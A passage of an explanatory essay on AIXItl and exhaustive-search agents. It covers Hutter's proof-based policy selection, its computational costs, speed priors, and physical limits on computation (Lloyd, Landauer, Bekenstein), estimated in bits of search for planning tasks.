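AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. A policy can be any program, including one that plans cleverly, so AIXItl competes with far better agents. It is hard to tell which policy is best, because a policy's true value is its expected future reward under the universal prior, which no program can compute exactly.

Hutter's solution was to make each program output a number alongside its action in every cycle. The number is the program's claim about how much reward its policy will earn from then on. A program that always output a huge number would win every comparison, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a formal proof that their claims never exceed their true value, whatever the history. The procedure has three limits, *l*, *t* and the proof length *l*ₚ, and runs as follows:

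1. Write out every string of *l*ₚ bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it produces no output within *t* steps in some cycle, its claim for that cycle is 0.
4. In each cycle, give every remaining program the full history and run it for up to *t* steps, continuing from its previous calculations.
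5. Perform the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the observation and reward, then return to step 4.

The first three steps happen once, before the agent acts. In the box with the lamp, after one press of the left button and with two presses left, four programs might compete like this:

| Program | Plan | True value | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left twice | 0.30 | 5.00 | Discarded, since no proof is possible |
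| B | Left twice | 0.30 | 0.30 | AIXItl follows it |
| C | Right, then adapt to the lamp | 0.35 | 0.20 | Loses to B |
| D | Right, then adapt to the lamp | 0.35 | 0.00 | Loses to B |

C has a better plan than B but cannot justify a claim above 0.20 within *t* steps. With a larger *t*, its claim might rise to 0.35, and AIXItl would switch to the right button.

Programs with valid claims exist. For example, a program can run the approximation from the previous section, in which totals only rise, for a fixed number of steps and output the total it has reached. Because more steps bring the total closer to the true value, Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI, "in some sense", as all three limits grow. This relies on approximating the value from below. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such an approximation may not exist if the agent pursues a more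 general goal than a sum of rewards.

### What AIXItl costs

There are about 2*ˡ*⁺¹ programs of at most *l* bits, and each runs for at most *t* steps per cycle. The proof search covers 2 to the power *l*ₚ strings, and checking one takes about *l*ₚ² steps, because each line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines. The two costs are therefore

$$\text{each cycle: } O(t \cdot 2^{l}) \qquad\qquad \text{set-up: } O(l_P^{2} \cdot 2^{l_P})$$

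Allowing programs to be 10 bits longer multiplies the computation per cycle by about 1,000, while doubling *t* only doubles it. AIXItl must also store the working memory of every remaining program between cycles.

The set-up usually takes far more computation than the cycles. A proof about a program has to specify the program, so Hutter expected *l*ₚ to be much larger than *l*. If *l* is 100, *l*ₚ is 1,000 and *t* is a trillion, the set-up takes as much computation as roughly 10²⁶⁵ cycles. The instructions for AIXItl are still very short, because they need to contain only a fixed procedure and the three limits.

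Code-breaking shows how AIXItl can fall behind AIXI. To read RSA-encrypted messages, an agent needs the prime factors of a public number. A very short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI needs little data to learn to decrypt. But that program is extremely slow, and Hutter conceded that no practical set-up time would let AIXItl find the factors.

### What the guarantee covers

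Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that has at most *l* bits, takes at most *t* steps per cycle, and can be proved in at most *l*ₚ bits never to overstate its value. Hutter defines the phrase to mean that AIXItl's estimate of its own value is at least as high as the other program's estimate of its own, in every cycle and after every history.

The theorem therefore compares the programs' claims rather than the rewards they would earn. In the table, AIXItl satisfies the theorem by following B, even though C would earn more on average. A valid claim gives a minimum for the expected reward, but only under the universal prior and only if AIXItl keeps following the same program. AIXItl may switch programs in any cycle. Hutter compared switching to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually difficult. He thought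 it would cause fewer problems between loosely connected episodes.

### Could a human-like program justify its claims?

Hutter concluded that if some program outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, within the same time multiplied by a very large constant. This conclusion requires the program to justify its actions as well as choose them.

The proof requirement alone is easy to satisfy. Any program that behaves like a competent person can meet it by outputting a claim of 0 in every cycle. AIXItl assumes that rewards are never negative, so a claim of 0 never overstates the program's value, and this is simple to prove. But the theorem then guarantees only that AIXItl's claim will be at least 0. As with D in the table, nothing makes AIXItl follow the program unless its claims are high.

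High claims about value are much harder to justify. To establish a lower bound on its true value, a policy generally has to find some environment programs that fit the history, confirm that they output every past observation exactly, and calculate how much reward its plan would earn in them. A shop manager can use last year's sales to justify a price cut, but she can't write a program that reproduces everything she has ever seen, down to the noise in each image, and then calculates the effect of the cut.

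Comparing claims also rewards policies for describing the record briefly, as well as for planning well. An environment program that contains a copy of the whole record and then gives the maximum reward is always easy to find. If the record is *n* bits long, this program supports a claim of around 2⁻ⁿ. To support a higher claim, a policy needs a shorter description of the record, and each bit it saves doubles the weight. A policy whose description is 10 bits shorter can therefore win with a plan that earns only a hundredth as much reward. In a long video record, the descriptions could easily differ by thousands of bits, which would outweigh any difference between the plans. A program that combined the best description with the best plan would beat policies with only one of them, but it would have to fit within *l* bits and *t* steps.

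Hutter recognised part of this problem. He doubted that a sophisticated policy could produce good actions without any justification, but accepted that the justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward within a reasonable time. Some programs never overstate their value but have no proof of this, or only a very long one. However, a proof can sometimes establish a high value without running slow environment programs, much as a fast formula for the digits of π can replace a short, slow one. A human-like program with high claims may exist for some limits, but those limits would probably have to be far larger than human-like behaviour alone requires.

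*A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (Di Franco, 2010) proposes replacing the proofs with statistical estimates and using sampled neural networks as the candidate programs. This removes the proof search and the need to justify each policy formally, but it also gives up Hutter's guarantee. The paper leaves experiments to a planned second part.

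### The fastest algorithm for every well-defined problem

The factor 2*ˡ* arises because AIXItl runs every remaining program in every cycle. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a method that avoids such a factor. It starts with any program that solves a problem, however slowly, and looks for a faster one that provably gives the same answers.

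It does three things at once. A tenth of the computing time goes to listing proofs, in search of programs that are equivalent to the original and have a proved limit on their running time. Another tenth goes to calculating those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, with a budget of steps that doubles after each failure. If *p* is any equivalent program with a proved time limit *tₚ*(*x*) on input *x*, the total time is at most

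$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

The middle term covers the time needed to calculate the limit, which is often short. For example, the standard way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps. If a method that took only *n*² log *n* steps existed and had a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about 5 times as long as that method on large matrices, even if nobody had discovered the method.

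However, the constant *cₚ*, which doesn't depend on the input, grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of *L* bits, it is about 40 · 2*ᴸ*⁺¹ · *L*², ignoring a further constant. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, *cₚ* is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The multiplier *dₚ* also grows exponentially, with the combined length of the program and its time limit.

Levin search, an older method, runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of *l* bits a share 2⁻*ˡ* of the time, and checks each answer. It has the opposite weakness, because it multiplies the successful program's running time by 2*ˡ*. It also works only when answers are quick to check. Hutter noted that people had still applied it successfully with care, and he expected the same to be possible for his own algorithm.

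In principle, the algorithm can speed up AIXItl, because AIXItl is a well-defined calculation once its limits are fixed. Hutter acknowledged that this would replace the factor 2*ˡ* with an even larger additive constant. The factor of 5 is also relative to the fastest program that provably computes the same thing as AIXItl, and nobody has shown that a fast one exists. Hutter says the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

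### Changing which environments count

Another approach is to change the candidate environments or their weights. Katayama removes the limit on program length by writing environments in languages in which every program is certain to finish. The agent can then calculate the value of each action to any chosen precision, because it can ignore programs too long to affect the digits it needs. Ties between actions would still be a problem, so Katayama randomises the last digits of the prior weights, which makes an exact tie infinitely unlikely. The agent covers more environments than any fixed time and length limits would allow, but Katayama designed it to help study the theoretical limits of computable agents.

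Speed priors keep all the programs but give less weight to slow ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002. *The New AI* states its central principle: the total probability of everything that takes longer than time *t* to compute should be at most inversely proportional to *t*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied Schmidhuber's prior and a variant of their own,

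$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum covers the programs that output *x*, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that *p* takes. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit of length. A 1,000-bit program that takes a million steps therefore has about the same weight as a 1,020-bit program would have if it took a single step.

The new prior predicts well when a computer can simulate the process that generates the data reasonably quickly (in polynomial time). If that process is deterministic, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictions. Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for deterministic processes, but Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee does not extend to random ones.

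In the worst case, the known method for computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the length of the history. For a history of only 100 bits, the main factor is 2²⁰⁰. The method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time method can exist for either prior, and the proof resembles the proof that AIXI is incomputable. If a fast program could approximate the prior, another fast program could use it to generate a sequence that always contradicted the prior's predictions. The prior would then never learn to predict that sequence, although it should learn to predict every sequence that is quick to compute.

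Predicting with Schmidhuber's speed prior takes only polynomial time when the data are quick to compute. But that time includes a constant factor of 2²*ˡ*, where *l* is the length in bits of the program that generates the data. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10⁶⁰. An agent using a speed prior would also have to plan its actions, which these results don't cover.

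## How much computing does physics allow?

Physics permits computers far faster than any that exist. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, compared with 2 × 10²¹ for the largest AI data centre of 2026. But a machine that has to try every candidate gains little from this speed, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. In a year, Lloyd's computer could try every string of 193 bits, which is about 24 characters of text.

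### Converting operations into bits of search

If a machine performs *R* operations per second for *T* seconds and spends one operation on each candidate, its budget is

$$\text{bits of search} = \log_2(R \cdot T)$$

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a computer that performs 10²¹ operations per second performs 3.16 × 10²⁸, or 10²⁸·⁵, in a year. Each factor of ten is worth 3.32 bits, and 28.5 × 3.32 is about 95 bits. The same calculation gives the following budgets:

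| Machine | Operations per second | Bits of search in a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 10¹⁵ | 75 | Exists, but estimates run from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ |
| Colossus 2, the largest data centre of 2026 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 96 | In operation |
| Molecular computer the size of a sugar cube | 10²¹ | 95 | Outline design, without cooling or power supply |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 158 | Bound only |
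| Molecular computer the size of a large planet | 10⁴² | 164 | Rough estimate based on known designs |
| Ultimate laptop (one kilogram, all energy in use) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 193 | Bound only |
| Observable universe since the big bang | 10¹²⁰ in total | 399 in total | Bound only |

One operation per candidate is very generous, since no computer can run a program and check its output in a single operation. If each candidate takes a million operations, every budget falls by 20 bits. A planner also has to use bits for future cycles, two per cycle in the box with two buttons and a lamp.

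The table mixes different kinds of operations. The data centre's are calculations with 8-bit numbers, the sugar cube's are instructions, and Lloyd's are elementary logic operations such as flipping a bit. Even a thousandfold mismatch between them would change a budget by only 10 bits.

### Brains and data centres

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to match a human brain. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, scaled up from the part of the retina that enhances contrast, and another of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Carlsmith (2020), in a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. Tim Dettmers estimated 10²¹ and called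 that an underestimate, but *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* disputes his reasoning and treats the question as open.

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 2⁸⁰ operations in 30 years. In that time, a person who learned by trying every possible program could get through only those up to 80 bits, or ten characters, long. People master a language and a trade in less than 30 years, so they must learn in some other way.

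SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its profile *Colossus 2* (2026) that the site's chips are equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s and draw 946 megawatts. The site ranks first by computing capacity, although Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site in Indiana above it by power.

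According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so exhaustive search has gained one bit with each doubling. The largest site that Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* projects for 2030 would have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, giving it a budget about two bits larger than Colossus 2's.

"Effective compute" is forecast to grow faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate a tenfold increase per year, from hardware that improves 1.5 times, spending that grows 2.5 times and algorithms that become three times as efficient. A machine that must try every candidate can't benefit from algorithms that avoid work, so it gains only from the hardware and spending, which together add about 19 bits over a decade.

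### Molecular computers and the cost of erasing a bit

The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a molecular computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Bostrom points out that this size excludes cooling and power supply. One cube would roughly match the raw speed of Colossus 2 in far less space, so it would add no bits of search, while a million cubes would add 20.

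Cooling is a problem because erasing information produces heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. As Lloyd explains, two different physical states never merge into one under the laws of motion. So when a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the difference must end up elsewhere, in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

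Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016), or 24 billionths of a joule for a terabyte. Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 150 million times the minimum for one bit. A data centre with the same power supply that erased one bit per operation at exactly Landauer's minimum would gain 27 bits of search. But if each of the sugar cube's instructions erased 1,000 bits, the cube would give off at least 3 kilowatts of heat, about as much as an electric kettle.

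Bostrom cites Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. The estimate assumes only known kinds of molecular machinery, but nobody has designed the whole computer. Filling Jupiter's volume with Drexler's cubes would in theory give about 10⁵¹ operations per second, a billion times more.

Heat rules that out if the cubes erase information, because a planet can lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. Even at 10⁴² operations per second, a computer the size of Jupiter that erased one bit per operation would settle at about 1,400 kelvin, hot enough to melt silver. Keeping it at room temperature would limit it to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This hundredfold loss of speed would reduce the maximum length of the programs it could search by only 7 bits.

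Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) describes still larger computers powered by a star. He thought that silicon production, if it kept growing, could supply enough ordinary microprocessors for one by 2250, although they would use up most of the silicon in Venus. The Sun's entire output could power the erasure of about 10⁴⁷ bits per second at room temperature. If testing each candidate erased one bit, that would be enough to test about 2¹⁸¹ candidates in a year, which amounts to a search over all 181-bit strings.

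### Can a computer avoid the heat?

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without them. For example, a machine could test a candidate, record the result, and then run the test backwards to restore its memory. This requires extra memory and about twice as many steps, so the machine could test about half as many candidates in the same number of steps, a loss of about one bit of search.

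In practice, computing still produces some heat. *Bits per Joule*, a summary of *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), argues that even quantum computers cannot beat a benchmark set by Landauer's limit over a complete cycle of operation, which includes preparing the quantum bits, measuring them and correcting errors.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a minimum power for intelligence itself. Because nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score in practice, Perrier replaces it with a weighted score, *I*, on a finite list of tasks. The main assumption is that this score is at most α times the number of irreversible operations, so α measures how much intelligence each one buys. If real hardware uses *F* times the Landauer minimum and runs for τ seconds, the power *P* satisfies

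$$\frac{P}{I} \ge \frac{F\,kT \ln 2}{\alpha\,\tau}$$

Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning is irreversible, because an agent that compares possible futures has to merge them or overwrite its memory of them. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely this holds. Bennett's method suggests that a planner could avoid much of the erasure. Without a value for α, the formula also cannot give the wattage at which AIXItl would match a person.

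The formula is more useful for comparing methods. If a brute-force search erases its intermediate results after every candidate, making the candidates one bit longer doubles the erasures. If the score barely improves, α falls by almost half, and the minimum power per unit of intelligence almost doubles.

### How energy limits speed

A computer that produced no heat would still have a maximum speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem shows that a quantum system needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where *E* is its average energy above the lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations per second.

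Lloyd applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as usable energy, *E* = *mc*² is 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum speed is

$$\frac{2 \times 8.99 \times 10^{16}}{3.14 \times 1.05 \times 10^{-34}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50} \text{ operations per second}$$

Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate slows down in proportion. Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, though Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Bremermann's figure, *mc*² divided by Planck's constant, is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's. The difference hardly matters for exhaustive search, because it reduces the length that can be searched by only two bits.

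*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that quantum computers can already reach the Margolus–Levitin limit if *E* includes only the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. To use all its energy and fill its memory, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

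The ultimate laptop would also have to correct its errors. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, removing the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He offers no design and warns that engineers may never reach the limit.

His figure for ordinary matter is lower. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would perform 10⁴⁰ per second. This is still only an upper bound, though small quantum computers do store bits on single nuclei. Gravity may reduce both figures. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's limit a thousandfold for parallel work, which would take 10 bits off its budget.

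### Memory and the speed of light

A search that tests one candidate at a time can reuse the same memory. AIXItl cannot do this as Hutter defined it, because it keeps the working memory of every remaining program between cycles. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information *I*, in bits, fits in a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E*:

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

The bound allows about 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a litre, but only a black hole reaches it. Lloyd estimates the ultimate laptop's memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by treating it as a litre of radiation. With one bit of working memory per program, the laptop could hold 2¹⁰⁴ programs, far fewer than the 2¹⁹³ it could test in a year. AIXItl could avoid storing this working memory by restarting every program in each cycle and feeding it the whole history again, but this would take more time.

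The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a computer can work together. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ultimate laptop, and in that time each bit could flip about ten billion times. Such delays matter little for exhaustive search, because different parts of the computer can test separate candidates and compare results only at the end.

Delays matter more when the agent has to act quickly. Light takes 0.47 seconds to cross Jupiter, about as long as a glass takes to fall one metre, so a computer of that size could not use all its parts to catch the glass. Bradbury, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, accepts that a planet-sized computer may be fastest for a limited set of problems, but prefers a star-sized one for the largest problems. A shorter deadline also reduces how much the agent can search. Cutting the sugar cube's time from a year to a second reduces its search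 by 25 bits, to 70.

Compressing a computer shortens the time signals take to travel around it. In the extreme case, a one-kilogram black hole, that time would be about as short as the time needed to flip a bit. The black hole would have the same maximum speed as the ultimate laptop, but only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits of memory. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. That would allow at most 106 bits of search, provided someone could program the black hole and read the answer from its radiation.

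### A computer made of the whole universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended the speed limit to all the matter from which light could have reached us since the big bang. This region has a volume of about *c*³*t*³, where *t* is the age of the universe. Multiplying by the energy density ρ*c*² gives the energy, and dividing by ħ gives the operations per second. Over the whole time *t*, the total is roughly

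$$\frac{\rho\, c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}$$

Lloyd left out small numerical factors, but a tenfold error would change the budget by only 3 bits. The total of 120 × 3.32, or 399 bits, is 50 characters, about one line of computer code. Going from a year on Colossus 2 to the history of the universe multiplies the number of operations by 10⁹¹ and adds 38 characters to the longest candidate.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) used the physical limits on computing to calculate a limit of about 398 bits for Levin search, a method that learns by searching through programs. If the shortest description of a process is longer than that, even a search that used the whole universe might not have found it by now without prior information. Özkural adds that the basic laws of physics might have descriptions short enough to find.

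He concludes that learning has to be incremental, with each discovery making the next one shorter to describe. Suppose a useful 900-bit program consists of ten 90-bit parts. A machine that can find and confirm the parts one at a time needs at most about 10 × 2⁹⁰ trials, which the sugar cube could complete in under a year at one operation per trial. Searching for the whole program at once would take up to 2⁹⁰⁰ trials, about 10¹⁵¹ times the universe's budget. Each confirmed part lets the incremental machine skip nearly all the remaining candidates, so it is not searching exhaustively.

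## Could such a computer plan by exhaustive search?

No physically possible computer could plan most everyday tasks by exhaustive search. In a year, a molecular computer the size of a sugar cube could try every message as long as "thank you very much". A computer made of the whole observable universe could try every message of slightly fewer than 80 keystrokes. AIXItl searches for programs instead of actions, but it could only search programs up to about 20 bits long on the sugar cube and 119 bits on Lloyd's ultimate laptop. When a task has structure, algorithms that exploit it can do far more without searching exhaustively.

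### How fast the number of futures grows

In each cycle, the agent picks one of *A* actions and the environment returns one of *O* observations, counting the reward as part of the observation. One cycle therefore has *A* × *O* possible outcomes, and *h* cycles have (*A* × *O*)*ʰ*. In bits of search, the full tree costs

$$h\,(\log_2 A + \log_2 O)$$

Each press on the box with two buttons and a lamp adds two bits to the search. The sugar cube can search 95 bits in a year, so it could look 47 presses ahead.

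Expectimax already needs much less computation than trying every plan, because a complete plan must give an action for every series of observations that might occur. For ten button presses, a plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions, so there are 2¹⁰²³ plans. Expectimax makes each decision separately, so it only has to search a tree with 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million.

Exhaustive planning works for some practical tasks. A heating controller that chooses off, low or high once an hour has 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, possible schedules for a day. Even if simulating each schedule took a million operations, the sugar cube would finish in under a millisecond. The task is easy because the controller makes few decisions and has few options for each.

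### Typing a message and moving an arm

Typing has far more possibilities. With 32 keys (26 letters, a space and five punctuation marks), each keystroke adds five bits, so a message of 80 keystrokes needs 400. A robot arm that takes one of 256 commands ten times a second needs 8 bits per command, or 80 bits per second of movement. Counting only actions, and allowing one operation per candidate, the budgets go this far:

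| Machine | Bits of search | Keystrokes | Arm movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cube, one year | 95 | 19 | 1.2 seconds |
| Planet-sized computer, one year | 164 | 32 | 2.0 seconds |
| Ultimate laptop, one year | 193 | 38 | 2.4 seconds |
| Observable universe since the big bang | 399 | 79 | 5.0 seconds |

A year is too long to wait for a reply, but a realistic deadline does surprisingly little to reduce how far ahead the computer can search. With one minute to answer, the sugar cube could still search 15 keystrokes ahead. With a tenth of a second to choose each command, it could plan movement 0.8 seconds ahead, and the ultimate laptop could plan 2 seconds ahead.

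That would be long enough to catch a glass falling from a table, if the arm could be controlled with only 256 possible commands, or 8 bits per command. An arm with six joints and 256 settings for each needs 48 bits per command, so even a computer using the whole universe could search sequences of only eight commands, which cover less than a second of movement. Fetching the glass from another room might take 30 seconds, which would require a 2,400-bit sequence of commands even with the simpler arm.

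Running a business involves fewer decisions, but each takes more computation to evaluate. A manager who chooses among 100 options every quarter has 100²⁰ possible five-year plans, or 133 bits, which is few enough for the ultimate laptop to enumerate in a year. However, simulating even one customer's brain for those five years, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would add 77 bits, bringing the total to 210 bits, more than the laptop could handle in a year.

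### Adding observations and models

Counting only actions assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world will respond. If the arm's sensors can return any of 256 observations, each cycle adds 16 bits instead of 8, and the universe's planning horizon shrinks from 5 seconds to about 2.5. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 bits, so searching a single cycle would take more computation than the sugar cube could do in a year. The video input that Hutter imagined for AIXI would need 65,536 bits per cycle.

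A careful programmer could avoid most of this cost. AIXI's environment programs are deterministic, so for any series of actions each program predicts exactly one series of observations. The planner can run every program on every action sequence and ignore observations that no program predicts. With programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps, the cost is about

$$h \log_2 A + l + \log_2 t$$

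If *l* is 20 and *t* is a million, the models add 40 bits. That leaves the sugar cube 55 bits for actions, enough for 11 keystrokes.

The formula no longer depends on the number of possible observations, but noise in the observations still raises *l*. A program that reproduces an image with 100 random pixels must contain 100 bits to describe them. Trying all programs of that length would take the sugar cube more than a year, before the agent had considered any actions.

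### Searching for programs instead

AIXItl avoids searching the tree of futures by searching for a policy instead, and that policy can plan by any method. Suppose that AIXItl acts once a second and runs every program for 10¹⁵ steps per cycle, so that each policy gets roughly the computing attributed to a human brain. The number of programs it can run per cycle is then the computer's speed, in steps per second, divided by 10¹⁵.

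| Machine | Programs per one-second cycle | Longest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 2 million | 21 bits |
| Sugar cube | 1 million | 20 bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10²⁵ | 83 bits |
| Planet-sized computer | 10²⁷ | 90 bits |
| Ultimate laptop | 5 × 10³⁵ | 119 bits |

Twenty bits is two and a half characters of text, and 119 bits is about 15. Different assumptions would not change these limits much. If a thousandth of the brain's computing were enough, each limit would rise by 10 bits, and lengthening the cycle from a second to a year would add another 25.

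Two other requirements are stricter, and the first is memory. AIXItl stores the working memory of every program, so if each needed a terabyte, the ultimate laptop's 2 × 10³¹ bits would hold only 2⁶¹ programs.

AIXItl must also search for proofs before it acts. In a year, the sugar cube could check all proofs up to about 82 bits long, and the ultimate laptop could check all those up to 178 bits. All the computation the universe could have performed in its history would raise the limit to 382 bits, or 48 characters. A useful proof has to specify a program and show something about everything that program might do, which is very unlikely to fit in 48 characters. People could supply the proofs, but then they would have done much of AIXItl's work.

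### How long is a competent program?

A program that contained a professional's knowledge would be enormous. For example, a neural network with a billion 8-bit parameters takes up 8 billion bits. But AIXItl can receive a record of human life as part of its history, so its program only needs to be good at learning from that record.

Existing learning programs are far longer than the limit. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains GPT-2, an early language model, in about 1,000 lines of C. Even if each line compressed to an average of 10 bits, the program would be about 10,000 bits long. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each. If only 1% of it described how the brain learns, that part would be about 60 million bits long, not counting the cell machinery needed to interpret it.

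Neither engineers nor evolution optimized for the shortest possible program, so these figures are not minimums. Programs in languages designed for brevity give a better indication of the minimum. In binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language devised by John Tromp, a program that lists the prime numbers takes about 170 bits. It would be surprising if a program that could learn a trade were shorter than that.

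However, nobody has ruled out a 100-bit program that learns quickly, and this possibility is the best case for AIXItl. Very short programs can have complicated behaviour, and a general learner doesn't need built-in facts about the world if it can find them in its history. If such a program existed and could support its claims about reward, AIXItl could find it on the ultimate laptop even if nobody understood how it worked.

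It is difficult to make the program both short and fast. AIXI's definition is short because it uses unlimited search in place of knowledge, and known short programs for general learning tend to be slow for the same reason. A program that learned well within 10¹⁵ steps per second would need a way to avoid most of that search, and the description of that method would have to fit in about a dozen characters.

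The choice of universal Turing machine could make exhaustive search more effective. A designer could give the machine 32 ready-made components, such as methods for recognising patterns or storing memories, and let every five bits of a program select one. The ultimate laptop could then try every sequence of 23 components. Some combination might work well, but people would first have to design the components, which would contain most of the information. The result would depend less on exhaustive search as the components became more useful.

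### Can better planning algorithms avoid the explosion?

In many tasks, different plans lead to the same situation, and a planner needs to evaluate that situation only once. In a town laid out as a grid of 100 by 100 blocks, a driver has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ direct routes (196 bits) between opposite corners, slightly more than the ultimate laptop could try in a year. But the town has only 10,201 junctions. Working backwards from the destination, a computer can find the best way onwards from each junction and combine the results into the best route. This method, called dynamic programming, takes a fraction of a second on a phone and gives the same answer as trying every route.

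This method works because the best route onward depends only on where the driver is. Now suppose that 100 of the streets may be closed, and the driver discovers each closure only on reaching it. The best choice then also depends on which streets the driver has found open or closed so far. Each of these streets may be known to be open, known to be closed, or unknown, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 2¹⁵⁸) states of knowledge for every junction.

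Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that when an agent can see the full state of a known environment, the time needed to plan grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. When the agent sees only part of the state, planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but few computer scientists expect one.

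AIXI always plans with partial information because, even when its cameras show everything else, it never knows for certain which program describes its environment. Dynamic programming also requires a list of states short enough to process, and an environment with only 100 on-or-off features can have 2¹⁰⁰ states.

Sparse sampling avoids the need for such a list. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced it in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For each of the *A* actions, the planner simulates a fixed number of random outcomes, *C*. It repeats this from each outcome until it reaches the horizon, *h*. It then estimates the value of each action by averaging over the samples, and picks the best action at each point. This takes about (*A* × *C*)*ʰ* simulated outcomes, however many states or observations the environment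 has. With enough samples, the result is provably close to optimal.

This removes the extra computation that detailed images require, but the total still grows exponentially with the horizon. With 256 commands and only ten samples for each, every step multiplies the computation by 2,560, or 11.3 bits. The sugar cube could then plan 8 commands ahead in a year, and the universe could plan 35, which is 3.5 seconds of movement. Kearns and colleagues proved that any method that learns about the environment only by simulating it needs exponential computation in some environments. For example, if only one leaf of a tree has a reward and nothing along the way indicates which one, the planner has to keep trying leaves.

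Even producing the samples is hard for AIXI, because a sample of the future must come from a program that reproduces the record of past observations. If the planner writes programs by flipping coins and the record's shortest description is 1,000 bits long, it can expect to write on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs before one reproduces the record. Practical planners avoid this problem by using a much simpler kind of model, so they no longer consider every program.

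### What a quantum computer would add

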